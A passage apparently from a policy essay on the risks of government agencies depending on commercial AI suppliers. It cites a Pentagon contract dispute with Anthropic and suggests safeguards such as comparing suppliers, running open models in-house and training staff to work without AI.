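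The supplier and the government may also fall out. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with a failed contract negotiation and went to court. A regulator in the same position could lose its tools during an investigation, or could use the threat of cancelling a contract to win an unrelated argument.

An agency can reduce these risks by never using a company's model to judge that company and comparing answers from at least two suppliers. It could also run an openly released model on its own computers. This would be less capable than the best commercial models, but an agency doesn't need the best model to sort public comments. Staff would also need to practise working without AI, because they might have to order a model's shutdown when they need it most.
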